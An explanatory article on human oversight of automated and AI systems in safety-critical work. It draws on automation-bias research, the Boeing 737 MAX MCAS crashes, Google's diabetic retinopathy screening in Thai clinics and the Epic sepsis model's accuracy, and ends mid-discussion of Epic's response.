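# Human-AI teaming in safety-critical work: human oversight, intended use and the operating environment

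## What human-AI teaming is, and why systems are not used as intended

Human-AI teaming means that people and an AI system share a task, and the result depends on how they work together. Researchers study it mostly within human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that deals with how people work with machines. The field's older findings come largely from aircraft cockpits and the control rooms of industrial plants. Human-AI teaming matters most in safety-critical work, where a mistake can injure or kill someone, such as landing an airliner or deciding which patient in an emergency department sees a doctor first. Developers of AI systems for such work usually rely on a person to read the output, notice when it is wrong and act in time. Safety therefore depends on whether the developers have correctly predicted what that person will do.

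Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and flags suspicious images. The intended use is the purpose, users and conditions for which the developer says the system is meant. In this case, the software is meant for adults who stand at a fixed X-ray machine, with a radiologist reading every image afterwards. The operating environment is the real place and conditions of use, including equipment, network, workload, staffing, rules and other people. At night in this hospital, the images come from a portable machine at the bedside, the network is slow, and one junior doctor covers sixty patients until morning. She soon starts to assume that an image without a flag shows no collapsed lung. Anyone who had watched a night shift could have predicted this. It is an example of foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended use that a developer could have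 predicted from ordinary human behaviour.

Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach their goals with a system in a particular setting. It depends on the software, the user and the place together, so the same red flag on a screen may serve a radiologist with two large monitors well and a doctor at a dim ward computer badly. A use error is something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result neither the user nor the maker intended. If the patient list re-sorts itself whenever a new image arrives, and the doctor clicks on the wrong name, she has made a use error. Calling it a use error does not settle how much the list is to blame.

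Human oversight means monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce the risks of its use, though European and American rules have their own wording for it. A radiologist who rereads the unflagged images every morning is exercising oversight, which takes much more than being present. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a study for the US military, cites a NATO working group's list of what meaningful control requires: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. The junior doctor is free to overrule the software and has the means to do it, but she has very little time and cannot predict how software meant for standing adults will behave on a patient who is lying down.

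### The quarrel over "teammate"

Some researchers accept all of this and still object to the word "team". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, traces the disagreement to two works from the early days of interactive computing. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider described a symbiosis in which the computer joins a person in making decisions, like a colleague. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart proposed a framework for augmenting the human intellect, with the computer as an instrument and the person at the centre.

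Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is a leading opponent of the teammate metaphor. He doubts that designers can build systems that live up to it, and expects users to be misled and disappointed. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), he also thinks the metaphor leads designers to imitate human abilities when they should exploit what computers do differently. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", terms that make clear that the machine serves people. The same review cites another critic, Sarkar, who sets a stricter test by asking whether the AI behaves like a human collaborator in all important respects. In *Can AI Make the Team?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington says that calling AI a partner is a mistake because it anthropomorphises the AI. *Applying HCAI in developing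 effective human-AI teaming* (2023) describes the worry about control that underlies these arguments, which is that people who think of the machine as a colleague may let it take decisions that should stay with them.

In the fullest reply, the National Academies committee conceded that current AI systems fall well short of what an effective teammate must do, but held that this is a reason to write down the criteria and build towards them. Team researchers define a team by common goals, assigned roles and interdependence, none of which requires every member to be human. Search-and-rescue crews, for example, work with dogs without expecting them to search as people do. A soldier's map or helmet improves performance but is not a team member, because it has no role of its own to coordinate. The committee also rejected the idea that teammates must be equal in authority or responsibility, and noted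 general agreement in the literature that the human should be in charge. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* reports that other defenders of the teammate idea find the examples offered for the tool view too simple to settle the matter, because they leave out the complex, parallel tasks for which people proposed the idea.

There is some evidence that calling an AI a teammate affects how readily people accept it. *What's in a Name?* (2026), in the journal *Human Factors*, combined a survey of 751 employees who use AI at least weekly with two experiments based on written scenarios. Employees who already saw their AI as a teammate accepted it more readily. When the researchers presented an AI as a teammate, participants credited it with more of a mind, which went with higher acceptance. Once the researchers controlled for that effect, however, the label lowered acceptance on some measures.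 The study did not measure safety, and acceptance is a doubtful stand-in for it, because a nurse who takes advice more readily will probably take bad advice more readily too.

Specialists are still debating this question, as the essays in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) show. The choice of label matters less for safety than the intensity of the debate suggests. The junior doctor and the red flag are interdependent whatever the flag is called. Calling a system a "teammate" does harm when it raises expectations the system cannot meet. An article in *Communications of the ACM* makes a similar point about "AI co-pilot", a phrase that implies a good deal about how the work will go, and advises developers to learn from the decades of research on operators in aviation and process control.

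### What watching a machine does to people

Much of that research starts from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and gain the new task of monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

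Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After long enough as a monitor, an experienced operator may control the process no better than an inexperienced one. The machine usually hands over because something has already gone wrong, when the person needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. The person also needs to know what state the process is in. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm has not had that preparation.

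Monitoring is also difficult, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can alert the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task", because the operator cannot follow the calculation at the computer's speed and can only decide whether the answer looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate.

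As remedies, she proposed a period of manual control in each shift, simulator practice, and automatic shutdown where shutting down costs little. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because good automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it until it can no longer do so. Two years later, the autopilot of a China Airlines jet hid a fault in this way. After one engine lost power, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, and the crew did not notice the problem. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell steeply.

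Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who only watch automation lose awareness and skill, which makes it hard for them to take over. The slower part of this loss is deskilling, the decline of a person's unaided ability after a period of working with a machine's help. Bainbridge already suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

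The more a machine does, the further out of the loop a person probably is. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale with ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the computer offers no help. At level five it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, at level six it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at level ten it acts and ignores the person. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, the software that puts the red flag on the X-ray automates much of the analysis but none of the action.

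Lecture slides hosted by NASA summarise what many in the field conclude from this work, which is that a higher degree of automation brings more benefit while it works and more trouble when it fails, because people lose track of the situation. The lecturers think that making the automation more transparent can reduce the trouble. Others doubt that the models predict much outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where the outcome depends on more than human information processing. Shneiderman objects that a single scale makes human control and automation look like opposites, though a good design can have plenty of both. The levels are still a useful vocabulary, but they are little help in predicting what a particular nurse will do on a particular ward.

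Behaviour is where Parasuraman and Riley began in 1997. They sorted people's dealings with automation under four words:

- *Use* is switching automation on or off by choice. Trust, workload and risk all influence it, and people differ so much that it is hard to predict.
- *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. It is a narrower idea than the "foreseeable misuse" of the developer's vocabulary.
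- *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help. Operators in some paper mills, for instance, rejected the automatic controllers.
- *Abuse* is the work of designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for what happens to human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley explained why even a decent detector produces many of them when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of patients with a condition and wrongly alarms for 5% of those without it. If ten patients in 10,000 have the condition, staff will hear about 500 false alarms and nine true ones. After a few weeks they stop running to the bedside. This is alert fatigue, in which people ignore warnings because too many have been false or useless. It would be odd to blame the staff, and the category of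 abuse is useful because it directs attention to whoever set the alarm threshold.

The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence (an error of commission when the advice is wrong) or to miss a problem the machine does not flag (an error of omission). A related failure is complacency, in which people check a machine less because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they normally do on a ward or in a cockpit. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice does not eliminate it. The balance between omission and commission errors varies widely between experiments. One aviation study recorded an omission error rate of 55 per cent and no commission errors, while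 two others found more commission errors than omission errors.

In another experiment from that literature, researchers gave pilots a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and all of them did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine on such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. This suggests that people's answers about how they will behave may not match what they do.

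Human factors researchers distinguish work as imagined, the designer's or manager's picture of a job, from work as done, which is what people do with the time and equipment they have. The experiment suggests that workers have an imagined version too. Written procedures do not close the gap because they cannot cover every event. Employers therefore rely on operators to fill in what is missing, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her idea of irony, a solution that makes a problem bigger, to the field's favourite remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation.

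### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing's safety assessment had relied on a person to catch a failure of the control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Its assumption about human behaviour was wrong, and the error is publicly documented in detail. MCAS was not AI, since it applied a fixed rule and did not learn from data, but the case is relevant because assessments of AI systems very often rely on a person in the same way.

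Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the reading from one sensor passed a threshold, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

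The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, took part in both inquiries. Its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reconstructs how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Based on these assumptions, it classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which determined how much protection the design needed.

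Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to MCAS. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column and noticed the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the pilots' response regardless of the cause. But a false sensor reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the two sides of the cockpit disagree about airspeed and altitude. The test pilots dealt with only one problem, while the airline pilots had several at once and had to work out which procedure to follow first.

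On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flying to Jakarta had this failure and survived it. After MCAS had pushed the nose down several times, the captain cut the electric power to the stabilizer. He then restored it, but the problem returned almost at once and he cut the power again. According to a 2020 investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot who happened to be riding in the spare seat recognised what was happening. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts in the maintenance log but did not mention using the cutout switches. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew kept countering it but did not fully counter the last few pushes. All 189 people on board died.

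In November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to cut power to the electric trim and leave it off. Four months later an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same failure shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. They appear to have found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that the load on the tail made the manual trim wheel hard to turn. The directive had told the crew what to do, but the procedure required more time and strength than they had. They seem to have restored the power to get electric help, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

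The NTSB report describes the pilot response Boeing expected only as "immediate." According to the House Committee, federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee also found internal Boeing data showing that one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, a condition the pilot called catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA or its customers, and no rule required it to. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were incorrect. According to Aviation Week, the four-second figure followed accepted certification standards, so other aircraft may have been certified using the same unexamined number.

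The crew of the Lion Air flight of 28 October landed safely, which gives some support to commentators who blamed the crews in the two crashes, but they needed the help of an extra pilot whose hands were free. The two captains who died each had more than 5,000 hours on the 737, although the Ethiopian first officer had only about 200. The House Committee found that pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed, and pilots who did not know about it could not predict its behaviour. The assumption about pilots was also not the only cause. The House investigators criticised the reliance on a single sensor, pressure to keep to schedule, concealment by Boeing and weak supervision by the FAA. If the design had compared both sensors, the assumption might never have been tested.

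The NTSB concluded that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed, and that Boeing's assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts affect a person's response. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, spoke of a gap between the certification assumptions and what the crews experienced. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint FAA and industry study had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

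### How much a human check adds

On these flights, one broken sensor both triggered MCAS and set off the many cockpit warnings that made MCAS hard to recognise. Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to MCAS without simulating the sensor failure, which treated the pilots' failures as independent of the machine's. Many arguments for human oversight make the same assumption, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters.

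In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition. The machine misses 10 per cent of them, and the human checker misses 20 per cent of the same 1,000. A patient is treated if either one flags the condition, so harm follows only when both miss it. If the checker's errors are independent of the machine's, both miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 per cent, or 20 patients. If the checker instead tends to follow the machine, she might still miss 20 per cent overall but miss 80 per cent of the patients the machine does not flag. Both then miss 0.10 × 0.80 = 8 per cent, or 80 patients.

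| Of 1,000 patients with the condition | Independent checker | Checker who follows the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the machine | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the checker | 200 | 200 |
| Missed by both | 20 | 80 |
| Machine's misses that the checker catches | 80 | 20 |

In general, if the machine misses a share *p* and the checker a share *q*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both miss is

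*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*) *q*(1 − *q*)).

With *p* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.20, the square root is 0.12. The independent checker has ρ = 0 and the follower has ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 2/3, a checker misses every patient the machine misses.

Automation bias is one source of such correlation. Another is that some cases are hard for both software and radiologist, such as a blurred image, so even a checker who never sees the machine's answer will not be fully independent of it. In both columns the machine alone finds 90 per cent of the patients and the checker finds 80 per cent, so a hospital that had only tested them separately could not tell whether its safeguard would miss 20 people or 80. To find out, it would have to observe how the checker performs on the cases that the machine gets wrong.

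## Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs matched specialists on stored images. But when nurses in eleven Thai clinics used it with patients, it gave no answer for more than a fifth of the photographs, so in those cases there was no answer for anyone to check.

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. A nurse can photograph the retina with a special camera, but Thailand has few people who can read the photographs. According to Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists.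 Half of these doctors worked in Bangkok, while most patients lived 100 kilometres or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The health ministry began a national screening programme in 2013 and aimed to reach at least 60 per cent of diabetic patients in each region, but it had screened fewer than half of them each year.

### The test on stored photographs

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, a team from Google and several hospitals, ran the system on 25,326 photographs from the national programme. They compared it with the programme's graders, who were ophthalmologists in seven of the thirteen regions, nurses in five and technicians in one. A panel of retinal specialists settled the disputed cases.

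The system flagged 97 per cent of cases of retinopathy serious enough to refer (its sensitivity), while the graders flagged 74 per cent. It correctly cleared 96 per cent of the other cases (its specificity), slightly below the graders' 98 per cent.

Both sensitivities are probably too high. The specialists looked mainly at photographs on which the system and the grader disagreed, so a case that both had missed usually counted as healthy. To estimate the effect, the team had the specialists also review a sample of photographs on which the two agreed. With that correction, sensitivity fell to 86 per cent for the system and 61 per cent for the graders.

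The team started with 29,943 photographs but left out 4,595, about 15 per cent, because the grader, the system or both had judged them ungradable, meaning too poor to read. The researchers acknowledged that this may have inflated the system's performance.

### Screening before and after the system arrived

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the clinics screened patients before using the system. A nurse photographed the patient's eyes and looked at the images. Most nurses could recognise retinopathy but could not grade it. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one said. If the images looked normal, the nurse emailed them to an ophthalmologist in a batch that might cover several weeks of patients, and the results typically came back one to two weeks later. If they looked abnormal,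 some nurses sent them by instant message, and an answer usually took days. The ophthalmologist decided whether the patient needed an examination. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the whole process could take up to ten weeks, which presumably includes the wait for a batch to fill.

With Google's system, the nurse took the photographs and uploaded them to a remote server. The software rejected any image below a set quality standard and searched the rest for signs of disease, such as leaking or blocked blood vessels. In principle it returned a result in less than ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic. If it found disease that needed attention, the nurse could refer the patient immediately. Under the original protocol, a patient whose photographs the system rejected also had to see an ophthalmologist.

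Some nurses wanted to use the system to improve their own reading of the images. Others thought it would help them convince senior doctors, who, they complained, often dismissed their assessments.

### What happened in the clinics

Beede and her colleagues regularly visited the eleven clinics, in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about what they expected from the system and how it had turned out. At the same time, a separate study tested the system's accuracy with patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision. Observation and interviews are a good way to find out why a system causes problems, but a study of eleven clinics cannot show how common each problem would be across Thailand.

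The system's developers had trained it on high-quality scans. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The share of patients affected could be higher. If a fifth of images are rejected, a clinic that photographs each eye once and refers every patient with a rejected image will send between 20 and 40 per cent of its patients to a specialist for image quality alone. The share depends on how often both of a patient's images are rejected.

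Internet connections were also slow and sometimes failed. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. At two images per patient, uploading alone takes two to three minutes, which limits a clinic that uploads one image at a time to 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse described a morning when patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and staff screened only ten in the first two hours. That is twelve minutes per patient, so outages or repeated photographs probably added to the delay. Some clinics had to reschedule appointments.

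When the system rejected a photograph, the patient had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or who had no car. Rejections also annoyed the nurses, especially when they believed that the image showed a healthy eye. They sometimes spent time retaking the photograph or editing it in the hope that the system would accept it. Retaking a photograph is harmless, but editing one is a foreseeable misuse that carries more risk, because brightening a dark image might get it past the quality check without restoring the detail that the check is meant to ensure.

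The trade magazine NZ Optics reported that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an immediate referral could mean expense and travel. Their motive was reasonable, but the patients they steered away were probably those who would have found the journey hardest, so a study of those who remained would tend to understate the burden of referral.

The system also brought some of the benefits its developers had hoped for. Nurses could identify positive cases immediately and with more confidence, which led to quicker referrals. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede also said that patients cared less about whether a machine or a person read their images than about what the visit would be like.

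### How the quality threshold became a cost

It makes sense to reject poor images, because a blur or a dark patch can hide the damage the system is meant to detect, and a guess could send home someone who is going blind. A strict threshold also does little harm in a test on stored photographs, where rejected images are left out of the calculation. But a clinic patient whose image is rejected still needs a decision, and the protocol required a referral.

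Most of these referrals were probably unnecessary. In the photographs from the national programme, about 12 per cent showed retinopathy serious enough to refer and about 6 per cent showed referable swelling of the central retina, with some overlap. If the patients with rejected images were similar, more than 80 per cent had neither condition. The share of unnecessary referrals may be lower than that, because a cataract or bleeding inside the eye can spoil a photograph and also needs a doctor's attention.

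Where the system and the Thai graders had disagreed about whether a stored photograph was readable, specialists who reviewed a sample sided with the system 71 per cent of the time. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the nurses were right to fault the threshold. A looser one would have spared some patients a journey, but it would also have let through photographs that nobody should rely on.

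Google instead changed what happened after the system rejected an image. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team amended the research protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records. A patient then had to travel only if the specialist thought it necessary. The drawback is that the review uses specialists' time, which was already scarce in Thailand.

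The team also considered other changes, including training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images. It began holding workshops at future sites, where nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists designed new workflows around the system. Beede sees this as part of a broader argument for studying users before deployment. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company with a competing product, welcomed the research and argued that an AI system should fit into a process where people discuss uncertain cases instead of just rejecting them.

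### The prospective study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported accuracy results from Thai clinics two years later. Nine primary care sites in the national programme screened patients between December 2018 and March 2020. This period probably overlaps with Beede's fieldwork, so the study can't be treated as a test of a system that Google had since repaired. The software gave its result and referral recommendation during the visit, and regional retina specialists then read every image as a safety measure.

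The study included 7,651 patients. A panel of specialists provided the reference answers for vision-threatening disease, a more severe category than the one in the 2019 comparison.

| Vision-threatening disease | Google's system | Specialist over-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |

Of the three differences, only the one in sensitivity was statistically significant. The system therefore read photographs from working clinics at least as well as the specialists who checked it. The two studies tested for different degrees of disease, so the drop from 97 to 91 per cent does not measure how the clinic environment affected accuracy.

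As in the earlier example of the two checkers, the separate sensitivities of the system and the specialists do not show how much protection the second reading provided. Of 1,000 patients with vision-threatening disease, about 13 would be missed by both if their errors were independent, and 86 if the specialists missed everyone the system missed.

The sites referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5 per cent. That total combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so we can't tell from it how many patients were referred because of an ungradable image. According to a review in Retinal Physician, 8 to 39 per cent of images in Thailand were rejected. If those are the rates at the best and worst sites, the same software was nearly five times as likely to reject a photograph in one clinic as in another, and lighting, cameras and staff would be the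 obvious causes to check.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Amy Yuan and Aaron Lee, ophthalmologists at the University of Washington, accepted the trial's accuracy results but called the benefits to care "implied but unproven". One of these was that patients might be more likely to attend a referral made on the spot. Yuan and Lee also noted that the national programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so a routine service that relied on them for the second reading might perform differently. They added that slow internet had no validated solution and that a patient with a correct referral might still find no specialist available.

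### From a correct reading to a treated patient

The two accuracy studies measured how often the system read photographs correctly. Beede and her colleagues studied what it took to get a reading and what happened to patients who did not get one. A short calculation shows that a system can read photographs very accurately and still do badly in a clinic because too many patients get no reading.

Let *u* be the share of patients with unreadable photographs, *s* the system's sensitivity on readable ones, *r* the share of unreadable cases that the clinic refers, and *a* the share of referred patients who attend. If all these shares are the same for patients with and without the disease, the share of diseased patients who reach a specialist is

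*a*[(1 − *u*)*s* + *ur*].

Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have the disease. A fifth have unreadable photographs, and the clinic refers them all. On the rest, the system has a sensitivity and specificity of 95 per cent. Half of the referred patients attend their specialist appointment. The clinic refers 312 people, 216 of whom are healthy. It refers 96 of the 100 with the disease, but only 48 of them see a specialist.

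A perfect reading of every readable photograph would raise that number from 48 to 50. Raising attendance from 50 to 60 per cent would bring it to about 58. Low attendance also weakens the case for a strict threshold, because referring everyone with a poor photograph protects only those who make the journey, even though it prevents false all-clears in that group.

An immediate result may help most by getting more patients to attend their referrals. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026), a review, describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5 per cent of patients attended their referral after an immediate AI-supported result, compared with 39.6 per cent after delayed human grading. In a trial with young people with diabetes, 64 per cent of those with abnormal results saw an eye-care provider when an AI system had examined them at their diabetes appointment, compared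 with 22 per cent in the control group. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening made people almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up. None of this evidence comes from the Thai clinics, but it supports the existence of a benefit that Yuan and Lee considered unproven in 2022. It also makes the slow uploads in Thailand look more serious, because a result that arrives after the patient has left loses much of this advantage.

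### Use in 2025 and 2026

Google now supplies the system, called Automated Retinal Disease Assessment (ARDA), through other companies. In October 2024 it announced that it was licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand. The model had by then supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand* reported that the partners still had to obtain local regulatory approvals, and described plans to bring the model into Thai public hospitals. Google and its Thai partner, Perceptra, aim to screen around a million people in underserved Thai communities over ten years, according to The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025). Google has said that patients will pay nothing themselves.

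Hassidim and Chou (2026) reported in *Google Research at The Check Up* that by March 2026 the total had passed one million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia. They wrote that patients could receive a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. In November 2026 Thailand's health ministry and the drug company Bayer announced a target of screening 4 million people's retinas with AI, according to the news site Sanook. These screenings will not necessarily use Google's system.

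Researchers have continued to check ARDA's accuracy in routine use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of about 1 per cent of the photographs from its use at Aravind Eye Hospital. For the Thai service, the most useful additions to such checks would be the share of patients at each clinic whose photographs were rejected and the share of referred patients who saw a specialist.

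## Sepsis warnings in American hospitals

Unlike the readings that nurses requested and waited for in the Thai clinics, sepsis warnings reach hospital staff who haven't asked for them and are usually busy with someone else. Their usefulness therefore depends heavily on how often they are right, when they arrive and who receives them. American hospitals have tried several sepsis warning systems. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, developed the Epic Sepsis Model. Duke University's health system built its own, called Sepsis Watch, and researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS).

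### Why the timing of a warning matters

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection that stops organs from working properly. About one in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. But early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat also occur in many other conditions, so doctors may be unsure whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing, even if the diagnosis is clear later.

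If a doctor orders antibiotics at four o'clock for a patient with sepsis, an alert at two could have saved two hours, but one at half past four saves no time. A simple tally would still count the later alert as correct because the patient has sepsis.

A sepsis alert may be of little use if it relies on signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Doctors who suspect it order a blood culture and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A model that uses these orders as inputs can predict sepsis quite well by picking up the suspicions of the doctors it is supposed to warn. Very early alerts are more often false because the signs of sepsis are weaker then, and some patients may get antibiotics they do not need.

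### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record and converts the sum into a risk score. It calculated a new score every 15 minutes.

In 2021 Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and their colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The researchers evaluated the model by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

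In the University of Michigan's account, Singh gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and had dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore predicted "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians." Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

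The Michigan team then counted alerts at a score of 6 or more, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18 per cent. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Staff would therefore have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

This number depends on the hospital as well as the model. If a share *p* of patients develop sepsis, and the model flags a share *s* of them and a share *f* of everyone else, the number of patients flagged for each true case is

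1 + *f*(1 − *p*) / (*sp*).

At Michigan, 6.6 per cent of patients developed sepsis. The warning system flagged 33 per cent of them and 17 per cent of the other patients, or 8.3 patients for each one with sepsis. In a hospital where only 3 per cent of patients develop sepsis, the same rates would give about 18 flagged patients for each one with sepsis.

The figure of eight patients per case is also optimistic. It includes only the first alert for each patient, and that alert is treated as correct if sepsis developed at any later point in the stay, even days later. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that staff who rechecked a patient at every alert, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, would have had to evaluate 109 patients per case. Evaluating so many patients for each case predictably leads to alert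 fatigue.

Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 38 patients, with or without sepsis, for each one whose treatment an alert might have speeded up. Of the sepsis patients it missed, 60 per cent got timely antibiotics anyway. These figures imply that the model flagged about 39 per cent of the sepsis patients whom staff treated on time, but only 21 per cent of those they treated late. Because the model tended to miss the patients whom staff treated late, it was a weaker safeguard than its overall sensitivity suggests.

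Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and ward nurses should have a higher one. It also said hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that in real use the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

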